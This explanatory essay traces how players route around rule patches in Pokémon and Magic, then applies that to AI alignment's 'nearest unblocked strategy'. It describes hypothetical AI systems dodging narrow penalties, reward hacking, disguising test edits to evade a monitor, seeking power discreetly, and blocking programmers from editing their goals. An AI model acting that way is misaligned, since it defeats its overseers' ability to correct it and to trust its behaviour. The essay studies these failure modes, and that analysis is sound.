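| All except Akuma | Ken | 50% | 0 |

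A player who can't pick Akuma always loses, because the opponent picks Akuma every time. A player who can't pick Old Sagat can choose the rival, who wins at least half his games against every remaining character. A player who can't pick the rival does best by picking Old Sagat eight times in nine and Ken otherwise, but still ends up slightly behind.

Jaffe and colleagues tried the measure on a card game they were designing to teach fractions. Each player had a red, a green and a blue monster, worth 1, 1/2 and 1/6, and could use a power card to change a monster's value. With a power card that added 1/2, a player who never used green won 13.5% of games, compared with 7.8% without red and 7.4% without blue. Green was the easiest to do without because the extra 1/2 only made it equal to red. Raising the bonus to 2/3 made blue too strong. A bonus of 2 brought all three figures to about 10.8%,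 so the designers could reject the first two versions without human playtesting.

For a designer considering a ban, a small fall means the option has a good substitute, and players would probably switch to it. A large fall could mean either that the option is oppressive, like Akuma, or that the game needs it, like the king's move in chess, and the designer has to decide which.

The measure is less useful for predicting what everyone would play after a ban, because it restricts only one player. A player who alone is forbidden to use Old Sagat does no worse, so the fall is zero. That result doesn't show that banning him for everyone makes Ken as good a choice as the rival.

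Predicting the new metagame requires the whole chart of match-ups. In *Metagame Balance*, a talk for game developers, Jaffe (2015) used such charts to work out which metagames could form among experts. *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* tunes all the match-up win rates together, using computer players that choose moves by simulating many possible continuations.

*Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016) objects that restricted play requires expert knowledge of the game, a computer player and possibly expensive simulations. The computer player also has to be good enough to find the exploit. One that never discovered the trick of replanting forests in Civilization III would perform just as well with it forbidden, so restricted play would measure no drop in performance.

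## What players do after a patch

When a patch removes a winning strategy, players look for another one. The new favourite may win for the same reason as the old one, be an older strategy that couldn't compete before, or depend on something the developer has added since. Each of these can look like a failed patch, but they have different causes.

A *close variant* gets its payoff from the same source as the strategy the patch removed. The shooter player who moves on after 2 minutes 59 seconds, for example, is still camping. Of the three outcomes, only this one counts as a nearest unblocked strategy.

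A *released rival* is an existing strategy that the old favourite had kept from wider use. If organisers ban Akuma from Super Street Fighter II Turbo, many players will switch to Old Sagat. They aren't getting round the ban, because Old Sagat was always legal and wins differently from Akuma.

New content can also introduce a problem. If the developer adds an overpowered character a month later, players will pick that character whether or not anyone has banned Akuma.

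A better-worded rule might catch the camper, but rewording the ban on Akuma wouldn't make Old Sagat weaker. To tell the outcomes apart, we need to know why a strategy wins and whether people could play it before the patch. Competitive Pokémon and the card game Magic: The Gathering are good cases because players and designers have explained their rule changes in writing, often listing the teams and decks involved.

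### Baton Pass

In a Pokémon battle, each player usually brings six Pokémon and has one fighting at a time. A player can spend a turn raising the fighter's statistics, such as its Speed, which decides who moves first. These bonuses normally disappear when the player swaps that Pokémon for another. The move Baton Pass swaps the user out but passes its bonuses to the replacement. A sturdy Pokémon can therefore build up bonuses for a dangerous attacker that wouldn't have had time to build them up itself. In a full chain, most of the team knows Baton Pass, and the bonuses grow as they are passed from one Pokémon to the next.

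Smogon, a player-run body that sets rules for competitive Pokémon, writes separate rules for each generation of the games. It first voted on the move Baton Pass during the generation of X and Y, released in 2013. Voters could leave the move alone, limit the number of users on a team, or forbid combining it with Magic Bounce, an ability that reflects many of the moves that would stop a chain of Baton Pass users. In the thread *XY OU Suspect Process, Round 3*, a player objected that the last option seemed to punish teams that used the Pokémon Espeon for ordinary defence.

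A total ban wasn't on the ballot. Many Pokémon used Baton Pass outside chains, and a participant in an early Smogon discussion, *Baton Pass*, set out the argument that banning the move would be "like cutting your arm off to cure a paper cut".

Smogon chose the limit on users and then repeatedly had to tighten its rules. The table covers the main format of the sixth generation, which includes Pokémon X and Y and the 2014 games Omega Ruby and Alpha Sapphire.

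| Rule | What players could still do |
|---|---|
| At most three Baton Pass users on a team | Run a shorter chain |
| At most one user on a team | Pass Speed and another bonus together from one Pokémon |
| No Baton Pass on a Pokémon that also has a move raising Speed and a move raising another statistic, with some exceptions | Pass Speed alone |
| No Baton Pass at all | Nothing |

The source for the order of the first three rules is *(ORAS) unbanning more than one baton pass user on the same team*, a request to drop the older limits once the newest was in place. On 14 July 2015, *Baton Pass Clause* (Dell, 2015) announced the rule on combining Speed with another statistic.

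A team in the thread *The effectiveness of Baton Pass teams after the nerf* shows how little a chain needed. It used Scolipede, which can gain Speed every turn without using a move. This Pokémon also had Iron Defense, which raises Defence, and two moves that protected it while the bonuses built up. It could then pass both bonuses to Absol.

The July 2015 rule stopped players from passing that combination, so they passed only Speed. According to *Baton Pass has been banned from ORAS OU*, the announcement of the total ban, Scolipede usually alternated between its two protective moves until it was fast enough, then passed to an attacker such as Manaphy or Mega Heracross. Some players gave Scolipede an item that made it harder to hit. Others gave it a berry and passed to Kingdra, whose ability strengthens critical hits. The team obeyed all three rules and still worked by building up bonuses on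 one Pokémon and passing them to another.

The council in charge of the format called its own clause unnecessary, because a simple ban on the move would always have solved the problem. It also called the clause ineffective, since Baton Pass teams could still get round most of the available defences and won often enough to harm the format. The council admitted that opponents could beat these teams, but objected that results depended too much on luck and on which teams happened to meet. It thought the weakened move had nothing left worth preserving. The ban came after Sun and Moon appeared in November 2016 and before a policy debate in early 2021.

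In that debate, a thread called *Baton Pass v12*, a player who had voted in the original test recalled how cautious everyone had been. Full chains had seemed like a small part of what the move could do, so it made sense to remove only those. Then players improved the shorter chains, and then the single passers, until most of the move's uses had proved too strong. A player speaking for several newer formats said they had banned the move to stop people from reinventing the strategy under each new restriction, as they had already done several times.

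Each successor in this sequence was a close variant. There were other causes in Sun and Moon, where two new Pokémon, Necrozma and Magearna, made unusually good use of Speed boosts passed to them. The council there considered banning only Scolipede, but expected players to replace it with Ninjask, Mew, Gliscor or even Combusken, so it banned the move Baton Pass instead. The council for Ubers, the format that allows the strongest Pokémon, also banned the move, and explained in *Baton Pass is banned from SM Ubers* that it preferred to remove the source of a problem.

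Players also improve strategies that nobody has restricted. The 2015 clause covered four sixth-generation formats but not Ubers, where Baton Pass stayed legal. In 2026, Taka's *Baton Pass in ORAS Ubers* proposed action against it. An experienced player in the thread said the older teams had depended entirely on a successful pass and often collapsed without one. From about 2024, players began building teams that worked without Baton Pass and adding the move as an extra threat. Opponents then had to guess whether a familiar Pokémon was carrying it. These players had no new ban to evade, so an improvement that follows a patch isn't necessarily a response to it.

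### The case for keeping the move

Players of the third-generation games, Ruby and Sapphire, had better reasons to keep Baton Pass. Later games have other moves that let a player swap Pokémon without losing momentum, but the third generation has no reliable substitute. Its council allowed up to three Pokémon with the move on a team and banned the move on one Pokémon, Smeargle, which had been especially effective in chains. *ADV Baton Pass Test* explains that the council didn't want to ban Smeargle itself because players also used it in a recognised type of team without chains.

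By early 2021, chains had returned within these limits. Two of the top five accounts on Smogon's online ladder used nothing but Baton Pass teams. The player nchmax explained in *Baton Pass v12* that the chains relied on Ninjask, which gains Speed every turn, and Mr. Mime. The most common way to break a chain was Roar, a move that forces the opposing Pokémon out and removes its bonuses. Mr. Mime is immune to Roar, so a player who expected it could pass to Mr. Mime.

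Nchmax agreed that these chains were terrible for the format but opposed a total ban. Baton Pass had appeared in at least 21 of 41 games in a leading team tournament, and 20 of those uses were unproblematic. Eleven of the 21 games involved passing bonuses or a protective decoy, so allowing the move only for plain swaps would also have banned ordinary uses. A limit of two users per team would still have allowed Ninjask and Mr. Mime together. Nchmax thought a limit of one might work, but many normal teams already had two users.

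The council banned Mr. Mime in March 2021. The ban barely affected other players because hardly anyone used Mr. Mime outside Baton Pass teams. A council member had tried chains without it and got unpromising results, but the council warned that new versions might appear and reserved the right to act again.

More restrictions followed. *ADV Baton Pass (again)* describes a later vote with five options, from keeping the limit of three to banning all passing of statistics. The announcement *SpeedPass in ADV OU* counts six separate restrictions on the strategy and asks players what to do about passing Speed, the most contentious part that remained.

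This looks like the same slow retreat as in the sixth generation. However, third-generation players benefited from a narrow rule, since most uses of the move in nchmax's sample were ones they wanted to keep. Second-generation players had no restrictions on the move in 2021, and several people in the debate said it was a legitimate strategy in that generation. A council may prefer revising a narrow rule every few years to losing the good uses along with the bad.

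The narrow rules also blocked harmless teams. The player who wanted the older sixth-generation limits removed had tried to use a Sylveon and a Celebi that both knew Baton Pass, and the software rejected the team. In *Implementing BP clause addition on the team building side*, players discussed Gliscor, which could carry one move that raised Speed and one that raised Attack. It might pass only one of those bonuses in a battle, but a check before the battle would still reject it.

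### Seven bans in Magic

Magic's Standard format allows only cards from recent sets. Players bring their own decks of at least 60 cards and spend a resource called mana to play most of them. Wizards of the Coast, the publisher, can add new cards several times a year, but it deals with printed cards that are too strong mainly by banning them.

A new set in April 2025 included Cori-Steel Cutter, a card that rewarded players for casting several low-mana spells. The card made a blue and red deck called Izzet Prowess the most popular deck in Standard. Hipsters of the Coast's *Cori-Steel Cutter, Abuelo's Awakening, Monstrous Rage, and more Banned in Standard* (2025) counted 140 Prowess decks, 42.3% of the field, at that June's Pro Tour, a tournament for leading players. Another 19.9% of players brought a combination deck built around Omniscience.

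*Banned and Restricted June 30 2025* (Klomparens and Klomparens, 2025) announced seven bans in Magic's Standard format, which had gone more than two years without any. One of the banned cards, Cori-Steel Cutter, was a new card that had become a problem. But it had also pushed aside the decks that were on top in March, and the game's designers worried that banning only the Cutter would bring those decks back. They therefore banned six more cards, mostly from the decks it had pushed aside.

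They also tried to prevent close variants. For the fast red decks, they considered banning only Heartfire Hero or only Monstrous Rage, but each card was strong enough to support the same explosive style without the other, so they banned both.

Wizards left Stormchaser's Talent legal in this round of bans, although the sample Prowess deck it published included four copies. It banned This Town Ain't Big Enough, which players often used to return the Talent to their hand and play it again.

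### Vivi Ornitier

The same sample deck contained four copies of Vivi Ornitier, a creature from that month's Final Fantasy set. Vivi produces mana, and an older card, Agatha's Soul Cauldron, can give that ability to other creatures. After the oldest sets left Standard and a new one arrived in August, a blue and red deck with this combination came to dominate the format.

At least five of the deck's players reached the top eight at each of the next three Standard events in Wizards' Magic Spotlight series. EpicFlix's *Magic* (2025) reports that the deck's share peaked at 54% at Arena Championship 9 and on the second day of SCGCon Orlando.

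Wizards' sample Vivi deck shared 17 of its 39 nonland cards with the June Prowess deck, but it no longer depended on the Cutter. Its main payoff came from Vivi and the Cauldron, along with Proft's Eidetic Memory, which had powered a different deck before the Cutter came out. The Vivi deck was therefore probably a released rival that new cards had made much stronger, rather than a close variant of the Prowess deck. The June bans may have helped it succeed, but Vivi had been on sale for only a few weeks by then, and players might have found the combination anyway.

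Wizards of the Coast resisted calls for an emergency ban that autumn, partly because players had already bought decks and planned travel. It also noted that a new version of the fast red deck was beating the Vivi deck more than 60% of the time. But it brought its next announcement forward by two weeks, to 10 November.

Klomparens, Klomparens and colleagues (2025), in *Banned and Restricted November 10 2025*, then banned three cards:

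- **Vivi Ornitier** was the immediate problem. The designers banned Vivi instead of the Cauldron because they thought Vivi was more likely to cause trouble again.
- **Proft's Eidetic Memory** could have supported a close variant. The designers feared that the deck might still be the best in Standard without Vivi.
- **Screaming Nemesis** strengthened the red deck, a likely released rival. The card helped red players beat two of the usual defences against them, gaining life and blocking with large creatures.

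New content can also turn an old card into a problem, as happened with Proft's Eidetic Memory. Wizards tested the card in a format with few good partners for it and correctly predicted that it would be unremarkable there. Seven months later, a new set added a strong partner, and later sets added more. The designers concluded that they should have considered how likely they were to print such cards, which they judged "extremely" likely.

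### Badgermole Cub and the return of Prowess

Badgermole Cub came out in the next major set, based on Avatar: The Last Airbender. This green creature takes little mana to play, and it gave its owner a large lead in mana unless the opponent dealt with it at once. The November bans could hardly have caused its success, so the problem came from new content.

Green players kept changing what they did with the extra mana. They started with decks built around a creature called Ouroboroid, then used Nature's Rhythm to fetch huge creatures. *Gebannte und eingeschränkte Karten zum 23. März 2026* (Klomparens and Klomparens, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the most popular version was Mono-Green Landfall, whose cards reward a player for putting lands into play. Wizards banned nothing in Standard during this period. Players switched between close variants because they had found something better or needed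 to beat different opponents.

By summer, the strongest version was a green and white deck called Selesnya Offense. Klomparens and Klomparens (2026) reported in *Banned and Restricted August 10 2026* that it was winning more than 57% of its matches on MTG Arena, Magic's online game, and was the second most popular deck there. This worried them because a deck's win rate usually falls as more people play it. They had few recent in-person tournaments to compare with the online results, since professionals had spent the previous two months on another format, but they banned the Cub without waiting.

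The designers also banned two more cards to stop an established deck from replacing it. One was Gran-Gran, which supplied mana to a deck called Jeskai Lessons. The other was Stormchaser's Talent, which had been in the Prowess deck in June 2025 and the Vivi deck that November, and was now back in Prowess. Players had switched to a newer card, Boomerang Basics, to return the Talent to their hands. The designers objected that a one-mana card shouldn't be strong both at the start of the game and at the end.

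This case is the closest parallel to Baton Pass in the Standard sequence. Wizards banned one partner but left the Talent legal, and players eventually had another partner to use with it. The new version was a close variant of the old one, but it needed a card that didn't exist at the time of the first ban. The designers had also written in 2025 that the loop with the Talent wasn't a huge share of This Town Ain't Big Enough's power.

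Prowess also benefited from Wizards' 2023 decision to keep cards in Standard for three years instead of two, which made more low-mana spells available at once. In its 2025 announcement, Wizards promised more care with one-mana cards, and in 2026 it drew the same lesson about cards that reward low-mana spells. Bans on single cards are narrow patches to this problem. Wizards said it was already designing slower sets, which would do more to change the mechanism, although the cards already on sale would stay legal for some time.

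### After the August bans

At first, green players hardly seemed to need the Cub. Wargamer's *The best Green MTG card got banned* (2026) reported that they had returned to Mono-Green Landfall, adding another copy of one card and an ordinary mana spell. Some had doubted before the ban whether the Cub was worth including.

This was closer to the ban freeing a rival deck than to players finding a way around it. Landfall was an older deck that Selesnya Offense had overtaken, and its strength came mainly from cards that reward playing lands. Like Selesnya Offense, though, it benefited from extra mana early in the game, which was part of what the Cub provided.

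The columnist Frank Karsten tracks Standard by adding up each deck's wins minus its losses at tournaments, ignoring negative totals, so a deck can gain share by attracting more players or by winning more. The August figures come from Magic.gg's *Metagame Mentor* (2026), and VICE's *Magic: The Gathering - The Best Standard Decks in September 2026* reprints the September ones.

| Deck | 18 to 31 August | 1 to 21 September |
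|---|---|---|
| Mono-Green Landfall | 27.8% | 12.0% |
| Dimir Midrange | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Izzet Spellementals | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Mardu Discard | 3.0% | 3.1% |

Mono-Green Landfall lost more than half its share within a few weeks without any further bans from Wizards, partly because a new set based on The Hobbit strengthened several other decks. Jund Sacrifice rose from outside the leading group to 12.2%. The new cards seem to have helped the format, although new content is usually blamed when a format goes wrong. The August bans are hard to judge because players were adapting to them and to the new cards at the same time.

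Izzet Spellementals, the new leader, came from the same family of blue and red decks as Prowess. It may have been a close variant that still relied on the many low-mana spells available, or a rival that rose once the related decks holding it back were weakened. The percentages alone don't show which. Its 16.5% share was far below the 42.3% that Prowess had reached in June 2025.

In October, after another new set, Walser (2026) still put Landfall at the top but thought the format looked healthier than it had in years (*Reality Fracture Reshapes and Revives The Dying Standard Meta*). Wizards of the Coast made no changes to Standard in its 12 October *Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2026).

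At the World Championship in November, the final eight players brought eight different types of deck. Selesnya Landfall, a green and white relative of the August leader, had 30 wins and 41 losses, according to Karsten in *Metagame Mentor*. Izzet Prowess won seven of its ten matches without Stormchaser's Talent, but only two people played it. The champion, Stefan Schütz, won all ten of his Standard matches with a deck built around a card that had been out for about a week.

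Wizards made no changes to Standard on 30 November either. Its designers thought the variety of decks was excellent, according to VICE's *Magic: The Gathering Reveals Final Ban List Updates for 2026*. But they banned Badgermole Cub and Monstrous Rage in Pioneer, a format with a larger pool of cards, where both had stayed legal after being banned in Standard.

The preventive bans are the hardest to assess. Mono-Red Aggro, the deck that lost Screaming Nemesis in November 2025, had only 1.1% of Karsten's total the following September. That is what Wizards wanted, but several new sets had come out in between, and we can't know how the deck would have done with the card still legal. The same is true of Gran-Gran and most of the extra bans from June 2025. Wizards may have prevented several new problems or taken cards away from players unnecessarily.

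### Entomb

Legacy, a format that allows cards from almost all of Magic's history, produced a case much closer to Baton Pass. Players of its blue and black Reanimator deck cast Entomb to put any creature from the deck into the discard pile, then cast another low-mana spell to bring that creature into play. This let them have an enormous creature almost at once without spending the mana it normally requires.

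Wizards wanted to keep Entomb, which many Legacy players loved, so it banned other cards that Reanimator decks used. The deck kept its core through several bans over several years. In the June 2025 announcement, Klomparens and Klomparens reported that Reanimator had a lower win rate after the latest ban but was still the most played deck. Wizards banned Entomb that November. The designers explained that the card made the Reanimator combination too easy to include in a deck that could also win by ordinary means.

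In the same round of changes in early 2025, Wizards also banned Sowing Mycospawn. The decks that used it almost vanished, which allowed a different combination deck to become the most popular one built from colourless cards.

In summer 2026, a new blue and black deck drew the same complaint as Reanimator had, that it could play an ordinary game while threatening a sudden win. This time the cause was a new card, The Fantasticar, from a set released only a few weeks earlier. The card was also succeeding in dedicated combination decks and in colourless ones, so Wizards banned it on 10 August instead of banning other cards used with it.

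## The nearest unblocked strategy defined

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, described a problem in AI design that resembles the unsuccessful bans around Entomb. His description is in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) dates the article to 2015 in its reference list.

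Suppose an AI ranks plan X highest, and the programmers add a penalty that they think covers everything bad about X. The AI may then choose X′, the plan most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty. Yudkowsky called this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" in earlier drafts. He explained that the AI doesn't need a hidden preference for the bad part of X for this to happen. The penalty removes the top-ranked plan, and the next plan in the ranking is nearly the same.

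### The happiness example

Some early proposals for safe AI gave the system the goal of making people happy. *Magical Categories* quotes one proposal to train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their values.

Yudkowsky's example assumes that programmers have succeeded in giving an AI such a goal. At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers give it more computing power, it understands the world better, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI does so. The story then continues:

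| What the programmers penalise | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Give them cocaine |
| Every drug on the current list of prohibited drugs | Invent a drug that isn't on the list |
| The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug | Build a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Any machine forcibly giving people heroin | Pay humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people happiness-producing drugs against their will | Run advertisements persuading people to take heroin |
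| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Go back to helping landladies, until it finds a way to make brains produce extreme amounts of their own opiates |

The AI turns to the machine, the paid humans and the advertisements as soon as the programmers block its previous plan. It plans the cocaine, the new drug and the changes to people's brains only after it becomes more capable and has more options to consider.

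The last penalty seems to work for a while. A programmer who checked the AI then would find it taking out the garbage and might reasonably conclude that the problem was solved. By the time the AI thinks of altering brains, it can also stop anyone from editing its goals, so the programmers can't add another penalty. Yudkowsky accepts that the story might end better if the AI always checked new plans with its users and let them correct it, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

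Some of these plans are more alike than others. Cocaine is an obvious substitute for heroin, while an advertising campaign differs more because it leaves people a choice. But every plan in the table scores well because chemically induced pleasure counts as happiness, and the penalties are all narrow patches because none of them changes that.

### Bostrom's smiles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a similar sequence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which John Danaher summarised for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. When the programmers add that it must do this "without directly interfering with our facial muscles", the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Bostrom also considers the goal "make us happy", which the AI achieves by putting electrodes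 in the brain's pleasure centres.

The brain stimulation is a clear case of a nearest unblocked strategy, since the AI produces the same frozen smile by intervening one step earlier in the causal chain. The electrodes are a less clear case because "Make us happy" replaces the old goal instead of adding an exception to it, so the AI is finding a bad way to satisfy a new instruction.

Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, meaning that an AI achieves its stated goal in a way its programmers would hate. In his account, the AI may do this even when it knows exactly what they meant, because its goal is to produce smiles.

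Another passage from the book, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers, has a delightful personality and earns money. The sponsor grows more satisfied as the AI improves, until the AI is intelligent enough to realise that electrodes would achieve its goal better. Nobody has banned anything in this example, and the AI behaves well at first only because it has no better option.

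The basic idea is much older. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading group notes on the book, traces perverse instantiation to genies and King Midas, and its application to AI at least as far back as *With Folded Hands* (1947). Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, cites Yudkowsky's 2011 example of an AI that maximises smiles by filling the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces. These are mostly stories about a single badly worded wish, and Midas never tries to fix his by adding an exception for food.

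### The formal version

Let A_t be the set of policies available to the system in round t, and let U_t(π) be the score it gives to policy π. The system picks

π_t = the policy in A_t with the highest U_t(π).

If the programmers dislike π_t, they describe a region B_t that contains it, along with whatever else they want to rule out. They then subtract a penalty c from everything in that region:

U_{t+1}(π) = U_t(π) − c if π is in B_t, and U_t(π) otherwise.

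The system chooses again using the new scores. Later its abilities improve, so A_{t+1} contains everything in A_t plus some new policies, and it chooses again. In Yudkowsky's own formal version, the choice just after the patch looks acceptable. The problem returns when the set of policies grows, because the new best policy is very similar to π_t but differs just enough to fall outside B_t.

The penalty has to be larger than π_t's lead over the best policy outside the region. Subtracting 100 points for heroin changes nothing if heroin scores 150 more than any other plan. Programmers can avoid this problem by removing B_t from the available set, which has the same effect as an unlimited penalty. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that hard constraints can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than regularisation, which discourages a model from drifting from its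 earlier behaviour. But a hard constraint covers only the policies that the programmers managed to describe.

A recent method for training image generators shows what such a region can look like in practice. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), part of the reward, z, is a preference score for each image. Separate detectors check for known exploits. The method replaces z with

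z − v × max(z, 0),

where v is 1 if an applicable detector finds an exploit and 0 if none does. An exploitative image that would have earned 0.8 therefore earns 0, while one that would have earned −0.3 still gets −0.3. Images earn no bonus for being free of exploits, since a bonus would give the model another score to exploit.

Here, the region B_t consists of images in which a detector finds a known exploit. An exploit that no detector recognises keeps its full reward. The penalty is also fairly mild, because a detected exploit with a reward of 0 still scores higher on this part of the score than an honest image with −0.3.

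When a monitor applies the penalty, B_t is whatever the monitor flags, which may differ from what the programmers intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* raises this worry about AI systems that seek power. People could give negative feedback whenever they see a system seeking power, but this might reward it for doing so discreetly or in places they don't watch closely.

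### The best option and the nearest one

The formal version has no measure of distance between policies, so a maximiser moves to the best remaining policy, whether or not it resembles the old one. Yudkowsky's article doesn't define similarity either, so "nearest" depends on people agreeing, for example, that giving someone cocaine is more like giving them heroin than telling them a joke is.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why the best remaining policy is often nearby. The system tried the banned behaviour because that behaviour scored well, so similar behaviours probably score well too. The essay's example is a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its programmers add a rule against breaking white vases, and next time it breaks a blue one. They later add rules for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with cloisonné enamel.

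The robot gains from working quickly and presumably gains nothing from breaking vases. Rushing saves the same amount of time whatever colour the vases are, so rushing past white vases and rushing past blue ones have nearly equal scores. When high-scoring options share a source of payoff like this, they cluster, and the best remaining option is also likely to be the nearest.

High scores don't always cluster. In a passage that IEET reproduces, Yudkowsky points out that dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly won't connect you to someone 90% similar to him. He was arguing that an AI with almost the right values could still be disastrous, but his example also illustrates a search without clusters. If someone blocks the right number, the numbers next to it are no better than any others.

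Training can also favour nearby options because it can reward only what the model tries, and a model that has learned one exploit will probably try similar things more often than very different ones. It may settle on a close variant because it never comes across a better exploit.

A nearby option isn't necessarily as harmful as the banned one. If programmers ban a robot from breaking white vases and it breaks blue ones instead, the result is about as bad, but if it only bumps into cushions, the ban has succeeded. The nearest unblocked strategy is a problem when it avoids the ban but still causes similar harm.

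### A worked example

Suppose honest play scores 60 and an exploit scores 100. Variants A and B of the exploit use the same trick and score 97 and 91. An unrelated exploit scores 70. The system always picks the highest-scoring strategy.

| Change | Exploit | Variant A | Variant B | Unrelated exploit | Honest play | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97 | 91 | 70 | 60 | Exploit |
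| Ban the exploit | Banned | 97 | 91 | 70 | 60 | Variant A |
| Ban the exploit and both variants | Banned | Banned | Banned | 70 | 60 | Unrelated exploit |
| Cut the shared source by 45 | 55 | 52 | 46 | 70 | 60 | Unrelated exploit |
| Cut the shared source by 45 and ban the unrelated exploit | 55 | 52 | 46 | Banned | 60 | Honest play |

Banning the first exploit lowers the system's score by only 3 points, because the system moves to variant A. Variant A is the nearest unblocked strategy and, in this example, also the best remaining option. If the ban were replaced with a penalty of 2, the exploit would still have the highest score, at 98. Any penalty above 3 would make the system switch to variant A, so raising the penalty from 4 to 1,000 wouldn't help.

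Cutting the shared source by 45 is a mechanism patch. It puts the exploit and both variants below honest play without anyone having to list them. The cut has to be more than 40. With a cut of 30, the three would score 70, 67 and 61, which all still beat honest play.

The unrelated exploit keeps its 70 points because they come from a source the cut didn't affect. A trainer who checked only whether the system was still exploiting something might think the cut had failed, although it had dealt with the whole family of exploits it was aimed at. The unrelated exploit is a released rival and needs a separate fix.

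Both the three bans and the cut lead the system to the unrelated exploit, but they differ once the system finds new options. Suppose it discovers another variant of the original trick that would have scored 95 before any patches. None of the three bans covers this variant, so it becomes the highest-scoring option. Under the cut, it scores only 50. The cut doesn't protect against every variant, though. One that would have scored 110 still scores 65, which is more than honest play, so banning the unrelated exploit as well wouldn't make honest play the best option.

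If variants A and B scored 65 and 62 instead of 97 and 91, the best option left after banning the first exploit would no longer be the nearest one. A perfect maximiser would switch to the unrelated exploit, which scores 70, but a training process that never tried it might settle on variant A.

### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and adversarial examples

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Arbital's *By Tag*, an index of the site's articles, gives a version for AI called Goodhart's Curse. If a score U stands in for what people value, V, then searching for high values of U tends to find cases where U is much higher than V. This helps explain why the system finds an exploit, but it doesn't predict where the system will go after a ban. In the worked example, variant A and the unrelated exploit could both illustrate Goodhart's law, but only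 variant A is a nearest unblocked strategy.

Reward hacking includes both the first exploit and any that replace it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that this condition is extremely strict. If the system can follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet the condition only if one of them gives every policy the same score. A patched reward is therefore still hackable in this sense unless the patch makes it rank policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem does not show whether training will find another hack, or whether that hack would resemble the last one.

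*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently. A proxy may track the true reward under ordinary behaviour but stop tracking it in situations that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches. In a traffic simulation, for example, a policy got a high proxy reward by making cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do. This was reward hacking, but it didn't depend on anyone having banned a similar strategy.

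An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model misread it. The classic case is a photograph that a model mislabels because of changes too small for people to notice. The attacker deliberately keeps the altered photograph close to the original. But a system that moves to a nearest unblocked strategy is optimizing for a high score, and any similarity to the banned strategy is a side effect.

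The two can overlap when the monitor is itself a trained model. If a coding model disguises a test edit so that the monitor misses it, the edit is an adversarial example for that monitor. A better monitor could catch the edit because the model is still doing what the programmers banned, but it wouldn't help with an AI that switches from heroin to cocaine when the rule bans only heroin.

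## The argument for the problem, premise by premise

Knowing what a nearest unblocked strategy is doesn't tell us how often to expect one. Yudkowsky's article on Arbital gives three conditions under which he expects them to keep coming back, and his story about the happiness-seeking AI adds a fourth:

1. The system searches for options that satisfy some criterion.
2. The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described every option similar to a bad one.
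3. The criterion leaves out part of what people value.
4. The set of options grows as the system becomes more capable.

If people add prohibitions one at a time, the system will therefore keep finding ways round them.

### Premise 1: the system searches

This premise doesn't require a perfect maximiser. It applies to any search that may find a similar result meeting the same criterion when someone blocks the first. People search this way too. Yudkowsky writes that when a profitable practice becomes illegal, businesses that expect no trouble for obeying only the letter of the law very often switch to something that barely complies. He concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. He names no cases, but the Pokémon players who kept rebuilding their Baton Pass teams are an example.

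But people don't always behave this way. The top Japanese players who avoid playing Akuma, though no written rule bans him, presumably want good matches as well as wins. Someone who cares about the purpose of a rule has no reason to look for the nearest way around it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the premise in the comments on Yudkowsky's article. He accepted the reasoning but doubted that anyone would build the kind of system it describes. He wrote that maximising something while ruling out a few bad solutions with an improvised penalty "looks totally doomed". If people can't write down exactly what they want, he argued, they need a system that doesn't maximise anything written down. He expected reasonable researchers to explore designs that work, or that fail for subtle reasons. He also suspected that AI researchers who dismiss the problem may only mean that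 advanced systems won't have explicit goals.

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano really disagreed about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options. He thought they would, and he expected Christiano to cite approval agents as a counterexample. These agents choose actions that an overseer would approve of instead of pursuing a goal of their own. Yudkowsky bet that they would turn out to maximise something too, once somebody worked out the design in detail. For example, an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted approval might flatter its overseer, and banning one kind of flattery would leave the others.

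Developers have since adopted rewards quite close to the kind Christiano dismissed, such as the image-generator reward that includes detectors for known exploits. Christiano was talking about much more capable systems, for which this method may still be hopeless, but he was probably too optimistic about what people would try.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, raises a different objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He denies that trained systems will mainly seek reward for its own sake. Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. The reward strengthens the computations that led up to it, which were about recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training. Turner sees no reason why it would then want to press the button, because it has never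 earned a reward by thinking about the button. It might even avoid pressing it, since that would train it to care about the button instead of picking up rubbish.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, since evolution selected for passing on genes and produced people who mostly want other things. Training also selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies the reward. If a system gets its reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours systems that go to red objects.

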